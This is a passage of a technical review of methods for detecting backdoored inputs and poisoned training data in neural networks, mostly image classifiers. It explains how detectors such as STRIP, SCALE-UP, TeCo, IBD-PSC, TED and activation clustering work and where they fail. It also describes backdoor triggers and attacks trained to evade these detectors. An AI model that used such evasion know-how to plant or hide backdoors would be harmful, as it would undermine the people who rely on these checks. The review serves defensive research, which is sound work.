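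The STRIP paper reports tests on three datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs), with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered inputs in each case. At a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP caught every triggered input on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. With a small trigger on CIFAR-10, the lowest entropy of any clean image was 0.029 and the highest of any triggered image was below 0.00000001, so the two groups did not overlap. On MNIST, STRIP caught every digit with a large heart-shaped trigger but missed 1.85% of those with a nine-pixel square. The paper states that a 1% false positive rate always keeps misses below 1%, but its own table contradicts this. It gives an overall miss rate of 0.46%, which is 1.85% averaged over four cases, although the table lists five.

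MNIST was probably harder because the network stayed confident about blended digits. Prediction entropy averaged about 0.2 for clean digits and about 1 for clean CIFAR-10 images, so MNIST left less room for a detection threshold below the clean values.

STRIP relies on the trigger working on any image and surviving blending. To test the first condition, Gao and colleagues built a source-specific trigger meant to make the network classify images from seven CIFAR-10 classes, from airplanes to frogs, as horses. It succeeded on 98.2% of images from those classes but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The entropies of the triggered images still had a different spread from those of clean ones, but a defender would need triggered images to use this difference. Gao and colleagues concluded that STRIP is not effective against such triggers.

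In early tests, the second condition held even for faint triggers, although laying another photograph over them seems likely to hide them. With a trigger at 90% transparency, almost invisible to a person, STRIP missed only 0.1% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 0.5%. It missed none when the trigger was a 70% transparent Hello Kitty picture covering the whole image. Later testers got much worse results with faint patterns.

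Gao and colleagues also trained a network to evade STRIP. The attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time, and the entropies of clean and triggered inputs overlapped. But the entropy of clean inputs rose above 3, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, and no longer followed a bell curve. A defender can therefore guard against this particular attack by checking the entropies of the clean set before relying on STRIP.

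### SCALE-UP: multiplying the pixel values

Many commercial services return only a label, so their customers cannot use STRIP. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a detector designed to work with labels alone. Earlier work had found that making a trigger's pixels brighter did not weaken the attack and sometimes strengthened it. Because a defender doesn't know where the trigger is, SCALE-UP brightens the whole image.

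With pixel values running from 0 to 1, it multiplies every pixel by 3, then by 5, 7, 9 and 11, and cuts any result above 1 back to 1. The score, called scaled prediction consistency, is the share of the brightened copies that keep the original label:

$$\mathrm{SPC}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S} \mathbb{1}\{C(n\cdot x) = C(x)\},$$

where $S$ is the set of multipliers, $C(x)$ is the label of image $x$, and the term inside the sum is 1 if the two labels agree and 0 otherwise. If a clean photograph keeps its label only at the first multiplier, its score is 0.2. A triggered one that keeps its label at the first four scores 0.8. SCALE-UP flags scores above a threshold. With five multipliers the score can take only six values, so a defender who wants slightly fewer false alarms may find no threshold that delivers them.

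The basic version needs five extra forward passes and no clean data. A second version uses about 100 clean images per class, because some classes keep their labels under brightening better than others. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of the clean scores for each class, then lowers an incoming image's score according to the ratio of the two for its predicted class. Over six attacks, this raised the average AUROC only slightly, from 0.928 to 0.933 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.905 to 0.909 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. When the network processed all the copies in one batch, detection added about 5% to the normal running time.

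Guo and colleagues designed SCALE-UP to avoid STRIP's need for probabilities and its dependence on a fixed trigger. In their tests, STRIP's average AUROC was 0.758 on CIFAR-10 and 0.745 on Tiny ImageNet. Nearly all of SCALE-UP's advantage over STRIP comes from attacks without a patch. When the trigger was a slight warping of the whole image, SCALE-UP scored 0.918 on CIFAR-10 and STRIP 0.475, about the same as guessing. On the three patch attacks, STRIP scored higher in five of the six comparisons across the two datasets, for instance 0.989 to 0.971 for a plain square on CIFAR-10. For detecting stickers, SCALE-UP is therefore slightly less accurate than STRIP, but it needs only the predicted labels.

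The choice of disturbance also seems to matter less for patches than for warping. When Guo and colleagues replaced the multiplication with random noise of increasing strength, the AUROC for the square patch on CIFAR-10 fell only to 0.939, while for warping it fell to 0.497.

Guo and colleagues prove that a triggered image keeps its label under brightening, but only for a simplified model of a network, and only as the number of poisoned training examples approaches the number of clean ones. In their experiments, they poisoned at most about a tenth of the examples. In practice, the network must have overfitted the trigger, learning it so thoroughly that a changed version still works. They warn that detection may get sharply worse when the attack has a low success rate. With only 0.4% of the training data poisoned, the attack worked less than 70% of the time. SCALE-UP's AUROC stayed above 0.95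 for the triggered images that fooled the network, but for all triggered images they report only that it was above 0.8. They also warn of failures on simple datasets such as MNIST and GTSRB, where a network can overfit clean images as well.

*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) identified the upper limit on pixel values as a cause of both missed triggers and false alarms in SCALE-UP. If the trigger is a white square on a grey wall with a brightness of 0.4, the first multiplier, 3, would raise the wall to 1.2, which SCALE-UP cuts to 1. The wall is then as white as the square, so the trigger disappears and the label may change as it would for a clean image. A clean black-and-white drawing has only pixels of 0 or 1, which stay the same after multiplication and capping. Its label therefore holds at every multiplier, and it gets the highest possible suspicion score.

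Clean images can also keep their labels because they have strong features. Hou and colleagues found that, on a network with a patch backdoor, SCALE-UP flagged 29% of clean CIFAR-10 images from non-target classes and 73% of those from the target class. If the target label were "speed limit", a detector with that rate would reject most genuine speed-limit signs.

*Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) addresses the problem with strong features by masking the image to keep only the part where a trigger would act, then shifting the pixel values slightly before multiplying them. Masking out the object removes the features that kept a clean image's label stable, but leaves the trigger in a triggered image. The method has to learn the masks along with the split between clean and poisoned examples, so it is better suited to cleaning a training set than to checking single inputs as they arrive.

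### TeCo: comparing kinds of corruption

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, also set out to work from predicted labels alone, without clean data or assumptions about what the trigger looks like. Their method, TeCo, uses image corruptions such as added noise. As a corruption becomes more severe, a backdoored network's accuracy on clean images falls at a similar pace for most kinds of corruption. The attack success rate on images with the trigger varies more, since some corruptions hardly affect it while others destroy it quickly.

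TeCo applies 15 kinds of corruption to the input, each at up to five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the lowest level at which the label changes, or 6 if the label never changes. The suspicion score is the standard deviation of these numbers.

Suppose we apply five kinds of corruption to a clean image and its label changes at levels 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4, which have a standard deviation of 0.49. The label of a triggered image changes at level 1 for one corruption and level 2 for another, and stays the same under the other three, which are each recorded as 6. The values are then 1, 6, 6, 2 and 6, with a standard deviation of 2.23. A threshold of 1 on the standard deviation separates the two images.

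This takes up to 75 extra forward passes, though TeCo stops testing a corruption as soon as the label changes. Liu and colleagues name this extra computation as the method's main limitation. They found that TeCo still performed well when they used only the lower severity levels, which avoids most of the passes.

TeCo's AUROC averaged 0.943 over seven attacks, five datasets and four network designs, two of them transformers. For each combination of dataset and network, its average over the attacks was at least 0.876, while STRIP's averages ranged from 0.554 to 0.885. TeCo thus gave more even results across types of trigger with less access, as its designers intended. However, a working detector needs a threshold, which AUROC does not take into account. With the threshold fixed at 1 for every attack, dataset and network, TeCo classified about 79% of inputs correctly. A defender without clean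 data has no obvious way to choose a better value.

TeCo cannot distinguish an image whose trigger survives every corruption at every level from a perfectly consistent clean image, because in both cases all the recorded numbers are 6 and the standard deviation is 0. Under STRIP and SCALE-UP, a prediction this stable would be the clearest sign of an attack. Large, bold stickers are the triggers most likely to survive every corruption. That may explain why TeCo's worst result in the main comparison, an AUROC of 0.682, was for a patch trigger, on a small transformer trained on CIFAR-10. STRIP scored 0.736 there. With a convolutional network on the same data, TeCo scored 0.911 and STRIP 0.790, so the problem does not affect every patch.

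Liu and colleagues also trained backdoors to evade TeCo. For a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, they reduced TeCo's AUROC to between 0.58 and 0.67. However, in one version the network's accuracy on clean images fell to 51%, and in the other two the attack succeeded only 37% and 30% of the time.

### IBD-PSC: amplifying the network instead of the image

Pixel values have an upper limit, but a network's parameters don't. Hou and colleagues therefore leave the image alone and amplify the network. Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which bring activations to a common scale and then stretch and shift them:

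$$\phi(a) = \gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the activations $a$, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in training. IBD-PSC multiplies $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 1.5 in several of these layers, starting from the end of the network, so the increases build up from one layer to the next.

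The defender first decides how many layers to amplify. Starting with the last one, they add a layer at a time until the amplified network mislabels more than 60% of a set of clean images. If that takes $k$ layers, they store five versions of the network, with $k$ to $k+4$ layers amplified. The score of an input is the average confidence of the five versions in the label that the original network gave:

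$$\mathrm{PSC}(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=k}^{k+4} \hat F_i(x)_{y'},$$

where $\hat F_i(x)_{y'}$ is the probability that the version with $i$ amplified layers assigns to the original label $y'$. IBD-PSC flags scores above 0.9. If the five versions give a triggered image confidences of 1.00, 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, it scores 0.986 and the detector flags it. A clean image with 0.70, 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10 scores 0.34 and passes.

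The method needs the model's weights, 100 correctly labelled clean images and five extra passes. Hou and colleagues report almost no delay, but they assume the defender keeps all five versions of the model loaded and runs them in parallel on different machines. A small device in a car would have to run them one after another.

The number of layers amplified greatly affects detection. When Hou and colleagues amplified every batch-normalisation layer, the AUROC for a faint whole-image trigger dropped to 0.664. Amplifying a single layer was also unreliable. On a network with a patch backdoor, a factor of 5 moved 97% of clean images to the target label when applied to the first layer, but only 11% when applied to the fifteenth.

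IBD-PSC gives a mathematical explanation for why amplification works. Assuming that the activations of each class follow a normal distribution, it shows that the target class of a backdoored network must have the widest distribution, since it has to include triggered images of every kind. Amplification pushes activations far from the centre, where a point most probably belongs to the widest distribution. The predictions for clean images therefore tend to change to the target label, while triggered images keep the target label they already have. By the same reasoning, clean images of the target class should also keep their label, so IBD-PSC should wrongly flag them.

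With patch triggers, IBD-PSC mostly doesn't flag clean images from the target class, although its proof implies that it should. On the CIFAR-10 network with the ordinary patch, it flagged 0.2% of clean target-class images and 1.9% of clean images from other classes. The amplified networks tended to move clean target-class images to other classes that are hard to learn, which Hou and colleagues call unexpected and leave for future work. Clean target-class images were flagged more often with triggers that are not patches: 18% with a faint pattern over the whole image and 69% with warping. The proof is therefore a weaker guide than the experiments to when the method will work.

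IBD-PSC also raises false alarms on networks that have no backdoor. It flagged between 2% and 3% of CIFAR-10 images, between 6% and 7% of German traffic signs, and fewer than 0.4% of images from a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Hou and colleagues attribute the higher rate on signs to overfitting, as Guo and colleagues did for SCALE-UP.

### Whether the later methods repaired the earlier ones

Hou and colleagues ran all four methods on the same backdoored networks. The table gives their AUROC figures for five of the attacks on CIFAR-10.

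| Trigger | STRIP | TeCo | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small fixed patch | 0.931 | 0.998 | 0.962 | 1.000 |
| Patch whose position and look vary | 0.884 | 0.748 | 0.969 | 0.972 |
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 0.453 | 0.675 | 0.644 | 0.998 |
| Slight warping of the image | 0.469 | 0.923 | 0.672 | 0.984 |
| Source-specific trigger | 0.431 | 1.000 | 0.614 | 0.986 |

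Every method does well on the small fixed patch, so the successors had little to improve there. STRIP scored low on the faint pattern, although in its own tests it caught nearly every transparent trigger. Liu and colleagues got 0.726 for STRIP against a similar attack on CIFAR-10 with another convolutional network, and 0.949 on Tiny ImageNet. So blending sometimes destroys a faint trigger, and whether it does seems to depend as much on the network and the data as on how faint the trigger is.

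IBD-PSC appears to fix SCALE-UP's clipping problem. It outperforms SCALE-UP on all five triggers, and the gap in false alarms is larger than the gap in AUROC. For the small patch, SCALE-UP has an AUROC of 0.962 but flags 29% of clean images at the threshold used, against 1.9% for IBD-PSC. Hou and colleagues overstate the gain in one place. They report an average AUROC of 0.731 for SCALE-UP over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, but the seven figures in their table average 0.874. The evidence also comes from the team that designed IBD-PSC, which had an incentive to tune it well.

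The results for source-specific triggers are the least settled. In Guo and colleagues' own test on CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP scored 0.971 against a source-specific trigger, the same as against the ordinary patch, whereas in the table it does barely better than guessing. IBD-PSC scores 0.986 in the table, but Le and colleagues, who propose a competing detector, say it struggles with source-specific triggers. Attackers can build such triggers in different ways, so one good result is only weak evidence that a detector will catch others.

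Hou and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how IBD-PSC works. One kind of attack tried to keep the amplified network accurate on clean images. For the patch trigger, the AUROC stayed at 0.986 or higher, because the defender's search for how many layers to amplify moved on to earlier layers that the attacker had not prepared. Another kind lowered the AUROC to about 0.88, but the network's accuracy on clean images fell to 83%, compared with 94% for a network without a backdoor.

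Most studies train on datasets with equal numbers of images per class, which real collections rarely have. *RPP* (2026), which introduces a detector for unbalanced data, provides a later and more independent test of both scaling methods as the imbalance grows. The figures are for a patch trigger.

| Training data | SCALE-UP: true / false positives | IBD-PSC: true / false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
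| Balanced | 100% / 19.3% | 99.4% / 4.5% |
| Most unbalanced setting | 67.3% / 54.1% | 51.7% / 17.8% |

At the most severe imbalance, SCALE-UP flags more than half of clean inputs and IBD-PSC misses nearly half of triggered ones. Even a mild imbalance raised IBD-PSC's false positive rate to 14.1%. The balanced row agrees reasonably well with earlier studies, which makes the imbalanced row more believable. A defender whose data is dominated by a few classes should expect these methods to perform much worse than the original papers report, and should measure the false positive rate separately for rare and common classes.

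### Newer methods and other kinds of input

*PSBD* (2024) disturbs the network with dropout, which switches off a random share of the internal units. It runs each input once without dropout and several times with it, then measures how far confidence in the original label falls on average. The fall is large for clean images, whose predictions tend to shift towards another class, whereas predictions for triggered images often don't shift. Measuring confidence is more useful than checking the label alone because some clean images keep their label under dropout, but with much lower confidence. The dropout rate is difficult to choose without having seen a triggered image, so PSBD includes a procedure for picking it.

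In object detection, the network draws boxes around the things in a scene and scores each one. Abbasi and colleagues describe the same sign of a backdoor here: disturbances that would normally move the boxes or change the scores leave a triggered detection unchanged. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) changes the background and records the largest change in each object's score, which is much smaller for trigger objects than for clean ones. The study also found ordinary objects that behave like triggers because the network has overfitted to their plain, striking appearance, and it calls these natural backdoor objects. They resemble the clean images that SCALE-UP flags by mistake, which suggests that such false alarms come from how networks learn rather than from one badly chosen disturbance.

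*STEP* (2026) detects triggers in audio with two opposite tests and needs only the model's predicted labels. The first test mixes a recording with other speech at several strengths, as STRIP does with images, and a triggered recording should keep its label. The second distorts the recording, for example by changing the speed, filtering out high frequencies or adding room echo, which should break the trigger and restore the true label. A clean recording should lose its label under mixing but keep it under distortion. One test might catch a trigger that the other misses, so the combination should cover cases such as the robust trigger that TeCo overlooks.

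*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) applies amplification to text-to-image models, in which cross-attention controls how much each word influences each part of the picture. The method multiplies the cross-attention by several factors and measures how far the response moves from its normal value at several layers and stages of generation. A small set of harmless prompts defines a region of normal behaviour, and the detector scores a new prompt by how far its response lies from the centre of that region. Unlike a simple count of unchanged labels, this doesn't require assuming whether a trigger makes the response more or less stable.

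The older methods also need adapting when a network doesn't predict classes. *TimeGuard* (2026) used three of them as baselines for networks that forecast time series, such as sensor readings. For STRIP, it blended each input with 100 clean stretches of data and measured the spread of the resulting forecasts instead of entropy. For TeCo, it applied four corruptions suited to sequences, including smoothing and shuffling short segments, and measured how far the forecast moved, because there was no label to change. It also extended IBD-PSC to layer normalisation, which is similar to batch normalisation. This extension matters for vision too, because many transformers lack the batch-normalisation layers that the original method amplifies.

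Repeated passes require more computation as the model gets larger. Huang and colleagues found that detectors that make several altered copies of each input took up to 4.29 seconds per image on vision transformers, more than 300 times as long as DetectViT on the same model.

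## Following an input's activations through the layers

A detector can also run the input through the network once, without altering it, and record its activations along the way. The early layers of a convolutional network respond to edges, colours and textures, and a small sticker changes few of these. If a flower sticker makes the network label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the early activations are therefore still much like those of other stop signs. By the last layer, they must resemble those of speed-limit signs for the network to give that label. The activations shift from one class to the other somewhere in between, which doesn't happen with a genuine speed-limit sign.

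*Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a detector called TED, which compares how inputs' activations change through all the layers of the network. Earlier detectors mostly examined a single layer near the end, where a careful attacker can make triggered and clean inputs look alike.

### TED: ranking the nearest clean example at each layer

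The defender picks $m$ clean images from each class, runs them through the network and stores their activations at every convolutional layer. TED then handles a new input $x$ in four steps:

1. Record the label $c$ that the network predicts for $x$.
2. At each layer, sort all the stored images by the distance between their activations and those of $x$.
3. Go down the sorted list to the first image whose true label is $c$, and record its position.
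4. Join the positions from all the layers into one list, the trajectory of $x$, and test whether it resembles the trajectories of clean images.

If $v_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest stored image at layer $\ell$ and $y(v_{(k)})$ is its true label, the rank recorded in the third step is

$$R_\ell(x) = \min\{k : y(v_{(k)}) = c\}.$$

A rank of 1 means the nearest stored image has the predicted label. TED uses ranks because layers have different numbers of units, so a distance that is large in one layer may be small in another.

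The last step uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which the clean trajectories vary most. The detector rebuilds each new trajectory from those directions alone and measures the error. Le and colleagues write this as

$$\hat R(x) = UU^\top R(x), \qquad e(x) = \lVert R(x) - \hat R(x)\rVert^2,$$

where the columns of $U$ are the main directions. A trajectory unlike the clean ones gives a large error, and the detector flags it.

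The ranks in this example are invented. A traffic-sign network has five layers and three classes, and the defender has stored ten clean images of each class. Clean trajectories start slightly above 1 and settle at 1, so PCA keeps only the direction (0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The network labels both signs below as "speed limit".

| Layer | Real speed-limit sign | Rebuilt | Stop sign with flower | Rebuilt |
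| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 3.56 | 6 | 9.56 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.38 | 9 | 6.38 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.19 | 10 | 3.19 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.19 | 4 | 3.19 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.19 | 1 | 3.19 |
| Error | | 0.44 | | 71.4 |

At layer 3, the nine stored images nearest to the flowered sign are all stop signs, and the first speed-limit sign comes tenth. Any threshold between 1 and 70 would separate the two inputs, although they have the same rank in the last layer.

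Mo and colleagues focused mainly on difficult triggers. Against a source-specific backdoor with a fixed trigger, TED caught 95% of triggered inputs, with a false positive rate of 0.75% on CIFAR-10 and zero on German traffic signs. Against a source-specific trigger that also changed with each input, it caught every triggered input on three datasets while flagging about 5% of clean ones. STRIP and SentiNet caught at most 7%. The paper gives no figures for ordinary universal triggers because existing detectors caught them almost perfectly. It also doesn't test an adversarial patch on an untampered network, though the argument about early and late layers should apply there too.

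TED sets its threshold so that a chosen share of clean images exceeds it, so it will reject about that share of clean inputs even if the network has no backdoor. With the share set anywhere from 1% to 5%, TED caught more than 92.5% of triggered inputs on all three datasets. Mo and colleagues also tried a threshold four standard deviations above the mean on CIFAR-10. It flagged 0.7% of inputs to a clean network and caught 92.4% of triggered inputs to a backdoored one, which looks like the better trade-off for most users.

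Of several attacks tested against TED itself, the only one that reduced its detection to chance also cut the network's accuracy on the target class to 50%. A later paper, *TED-LaST* (2025), reports that attackers can defeat TED by distorting the relations between neighbours. To counter this, it adds label supervision and weights some layers more than others.

### TED++: limiting how far away a neighbour can be

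A rank records which stored image is nearest but not how near it is. Suppose that at layer 3 the clean speed-limit signs all lie within 6 units of one another, while a triggered input lies 40 units from the nearest speed-limit sign and 42 from the nearest stop sign. The triggered input's rank is 1, the best possible, even though it is far from every clean image.

Le and colleagues observed this in a backdoored ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. The triggered inputs started among the clean ones, drifted out of the region that clean inputs occupy, and rejoined them near the end of the network. Most still had the lowest possible rank while they were outside that region. The problem gets worse when the defender has few stored images and in layers with many units, where a point's nearest and farthest neighbours are at similar distances, so small differences decide their order.

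TED++ adds a distance limit $\tau_\ell$ at each layer. Le and colleagues picture the clean activations of a class as a thin surface and the limit as the radius of a tube around it. Let $h_\ell(x)$ be the activations of $x$ at layer $\ell$, let $v^*$ be the nearest stored image of the predicted class, and let $|V|$ be the total number of stored images. The rank becomes

$$R_\ell(x) = \begin{cases} |V| & \text{if } \lVert h_\ell(x) - h_\ell(v^*)\rVert > \tau_\ell,\\ \min\{k : y(v_{(k)}) = c\} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

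TED++ assigns the worst rank at any layer where an input is beyond the limit. In the invented example, an input with ranks 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 has a reconstruction error of zero, so TED would pass it. If the input lies outside the tube at layer 3, TED++ changes its ranks to 3, 2, 30, 1, 1, and the error rises to 788. A clean input beyond the limit at one layer would get the same penalty, so TED++'s accuracy depends heavily on how the defender sets $\tau_\ell$.

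The paper describes that choice in ways that don't quite agree. Its main formula takes the $\lceil \beta m\rceil$ stored images of each class nearest to $x$, with $\beta = 0.5$, and sets $\tau_\ell$ to the largest distance between any two images of the same class among them. With two stored images per class, that selects only one image, whose distance from itself is zero, and every input would then fall outside the tube. Elsewhere the paper measures from the nearest neighbour instead:

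$$\tau_\ell = \max_{v' \in N(v^*)} \lVert h_\ell(v^*) - h_\ell(v')\rVert,$$

where $N(v^*)$ holds the $\lceil \beta m\rceil$ stored images closest to $v^*$. This version works with two images per class, the smallest number Le and colleagues tested, so it is probably closer to what they ran. The printed algorithm has a separate slip: it ranks $v^*$ only among images of its own class, where it always comes first. Anyone rebuilding TED++ should check the published code.

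Le and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 0.5 and 0.9. A higher value lets one unusual clean image loosen the limit, and a lower one makes the limit too strict.

### How much clean data the two methods need

Mo and colleagues used 200 clean images per class in their larger tests, or 16,600 images for a face dataset with 83 classes. Few defenders have that many trusted examples. Le and colleagues repeated their tests with two to 20 images per class. The table gives AUROC averaged over nine attacks.

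| Clean images per class | TED, CIFAR-10 | TED++, CIFAR-10 | TED, traffic signs | TED++, traffic signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.952 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.836 | 0.985 | 0.937 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.830 | 0.967 | 0.907 | 0.958 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.946 | 0.650 | 0.878 |

TED's performance declines gradually as the number of clean images falls to five per class, then drops sharply. With two per class, its AUROC against a faint whole-image pattern was 0.37 on CIFAR-10 and 0.14 on traffic signs, so triggered inputs tended to score as more normal than clean ones. Le and colleagues overstate this decline in one place, saying that TED scores below 0.7 on CIFAR-10 with fewer than 100 clean images, although their table shows 0.83 with 50.

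The distance limit matters less for a plain sticker. Against a small white square on CIFAR-10, with 20 images per class, TED scored 0.955 and TED++ scored 0.995. On traffic signs, TED was slightly ahead, by 0.957 to 0.938 with five images per class and 0.923 to 0.891 with two. Gaps of this size may be noise, since the test sets may have been small. Every CIFAR-10 score in the comparison is a multiple of 0.0004, which is what 50 triggered and 50 clean test images would produce. The large average differences are harder to explain as noise.

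A clean set may also lack some classes. If the network predicts a label with no stored images, TED++ replaces it with the highest-scoring label that has some. Le and colleagues removed up to 40% of the classes. With five images for each remaining class, the average AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.880 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.958 to 0.869 on traffic signs. The AUROC for the white square on CIFAR-10 fell more than the average, from 0.994 to 0.866. On Tiny ImageNet, with two images per class, the average rose from 0.810 to 0.875. Le and colleagues attribute this rise to fewer classes adding noise to the ranks.

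The results may be worse than these averages when the missing class is the target label. The replacement could well be the input's true label, and the input would then have clean neighbours of the right class at every layer. The published table does not separate this case from the others. A defender should at least have clean examples of the labels an attacker would most want, such as a high speed limit.

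### Access and storage

Besides white-box access, both methods need space to store every clean image's activations at each layer they use. In the usual version of ResNet-18 for 32 × 32 pixel images, the 17 main convolutional layers produce about 557,000 values per image, or 2.2 megabytes at four bytes each. The activations for 20 images from each of ten classes take up about 450 megabytes, and those for two images from each class take up about 45. The space needed per image grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

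Memory limits can force a defender to leave out layers of larger networks. When *TimeGuard* adapted TED and TED++ to forecasting networks, it had to restrict both to 20 layers of one network and five layers of two others. But accuracy mostly stayed above 90% when Mo and colleagues kept only random subsets of the convolutional layers, down to a quarter of them. Each layer matters more in a shallow network. On a four-layer network, TED's AUROC against one source-specific attack was 0.74 with the convolutional layers alone and 0.98 with the other layers added.

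Each input needs only one forward pass, followed by a comparison with every stored image at every layer. Le and colleagues found that TED++ took about as long as other input-level detectors on ResNet-18 with five clean images per class, but they warn that the ranking could require a lot of computation in very deep networks. DetectViT, Huang and colleagues' detector for vision transformers, stores two thresholds and no activations.

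### Beatrix: which features are active together

Another way to save storage is to extract more information from a single layer. In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) measure how strongly a layer's feature maps are active in the same places. By the final layers, a stop sign with a flower may activate the same maps as a speed-limit sign, but probably in a different combination.

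If a layer has $n$ feature maps, the matrix $v$ has one row per map and one column per position in the image. Beatrix calculates

$$G^{(p)} = \left(v^p (v^p)^\top\right)^{1/p}$$

for $p = 1, 2, 3, 4$, raising each element to the given power. With $p = 1$, this is the ordinary Gram matrix, in which each entry multiplies two maps position by position and adds up the results. Higher powers give more weight to the strongest activations. Suppose two maps have the values (1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 1) at three positions. Their entry is 1×0 + 0×3 + 2×1 = 2. If a sticker raises the last value of the second map from 1 to 4, the entry becomes 8.

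Beatrix learns the normal range of each entry from clean images of the predicted class. The range is the median plus or minus ten times the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that median. If the entry above has a median of 2 and a MAD of 0.1, its range runs from 1 to 3. An entry inside the range scores 0, and an entry of 8 scores (8 − 3)/3 = 1.67. The input's score is the average over all entries, and the defender sets the threshold at a percentile of the clean scores. Medians are a sensible choice because a layer with 512 maps has about 525,000 entries over the four powers, and the defender may have only 30 images per class to learn their ranges from.

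Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix on 2,000 triggered and 2,000 clean inputs per dataset. For universal triggers, it caught 99.8% of triggered inputs on traffic signs and 97.2% on CIFAR-10, with false positive rates of about 3.7% and 2.9% implied by their precision figures. Their own version of SentiNet caught 91.5% and 90.3% at nearly the same false positive rates. When the trigger changed with each input, Beatrix caught at least 99% and SentiNet caught none. Beatrix took 35 microseconds per input, which seems to exclude the network's ordinary forward pass.

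Beatrix also seems to tolerate a small or contaminated clean set. It still identified the target label with eight clean images per class instead of 30, and when up to five of the 30 images carried triggers. These tests measured whether it found the target label, so they are weaker evidence of how well it separates individual triggered inputs from clean ones.

Later results for Beatrix are worse. Mo and colleagues found that with a source-specific trigger that changed with each input, Beatrix flagged 47% of CIFAR-10 images and 63% of traffic signs that carried a trigger but kept their correct label. Abbasi and colleagues note that methods that inspect activations can fail when a trigger spreads its influence over many units. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Beatrix to look for poisoned examples in training data, with 30 clean images per class. Averaged over the attacks on each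 dataset, it caught 81% on CIFAR-10, 37% on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) and 54% on Tiny ImageNet. Even with an ordinary patch on CIFAR-10, it caught only 62%. The network had already trained on these images, so the task differs from screening new inputs, but the gap is large enough that a defender should not rely on the original figures.

### SCR: comparing each example with its own clean mixture

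Yang and colleagues suspect that detectors like Beatrix struggle because clean images of one class differ so much among themselves. A fixed average describes none of them well. Their method, SCR, builds a separate point of comparison for each training example by mixing the activations of clean images with the same label. If $h$ holds the example's activations and $h^r_j$ those of clean image $j$, SCR finds the weights

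$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_\alpha \Big\lVert h - \sum_j \alpha_j h^r_j\Big\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert^2, \qquad \alpha_j \ge 0,\ \ \sum_j \alpha_j = 1,$$

where $\lambda$ discourages the method from relying on a few images. It then subtracts the mixture, leaving a residual $r = h - \sum_j \alpha^*_j h^r_j$ that the clean images cannot account for.

A large residual may only be the result of an unusual photograph, so SCR looks for residuals that share a direction. It estimates a common shift within each class, selects any class whose shift is far larger than the median, and flags the examples in that class that lie furthest along the shift. Without the class selection step, the false positive rate rose from 2% or less to between 47% and 63%.

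With the same 30 clean images per class, SCR caught 98.2% of the examples with an ordinary patch on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 1.0% of clean ones. Averaged over the attacks, it caught more than 99.5% on all three datasets, with false positive rates of 2% or less, and it removed nothing from training sets that contained no poison. However, datasets with many classes require many trusted images, such as 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet. SCR also assumes a single target label and needs enough poisoned examples to reveal their common shift, so it can screen a training set but not a single input to a deployed network.

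## Finding poisoned training examples by clustering activations

Activation clustering, an older method from Chen and colleagues, can screen a training set without any trusted images, whereas SCR needs them for every class. It takes the activations at one layer near the end of the network and compares examples that share a label, rather than following each example from layer to layer. If an attacker has added stop signs with stickers and labelled them "speed limit", the images with that label should fall into two groups.

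Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter some of the training data, including the labels, but cannot influence the training process or the finished network.

### From training data to two clusters

The defender works through five steps:

1. Train a network on the whole untrusted dataset.
2. Run every training example through it and store the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
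3. Sort the stored activations by label.
4. For each label, reduce the activations to about ten numbers per example.
5. Split each label's examples into two clusters and decide whether either one is poison.

Chen and colleagues detected poisoned examples better on MNIST's handwritten digits when they used only the last hidden layer. They suggest that earlier layers respond to simple features that are of little use for detecting poisoning and may only add noise.

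The fourth step uses independent component analysis (ICA) to reduce the data to a few directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible. This reduction helps because clustering depends on distances, which are unreliable in large layers, as they are for TED. ICA worked better than the more common principal component analysis, and keeping 6, 10 or 14 components made little difference.

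Chen and colleagues use k-means to split the examples into two clusters. The algorithm starts with two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It returns two clusters even when every example is genuine, so the defender needs a rule for deciding whether either cluster is poisoned.

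### Three rules for judging a cluster

In Chen and colleagues' test on MNIST, the attacker stamped a small pattern in the corner of some 9s and labelled them 0, until these altered images made up 15% of the 0 class.

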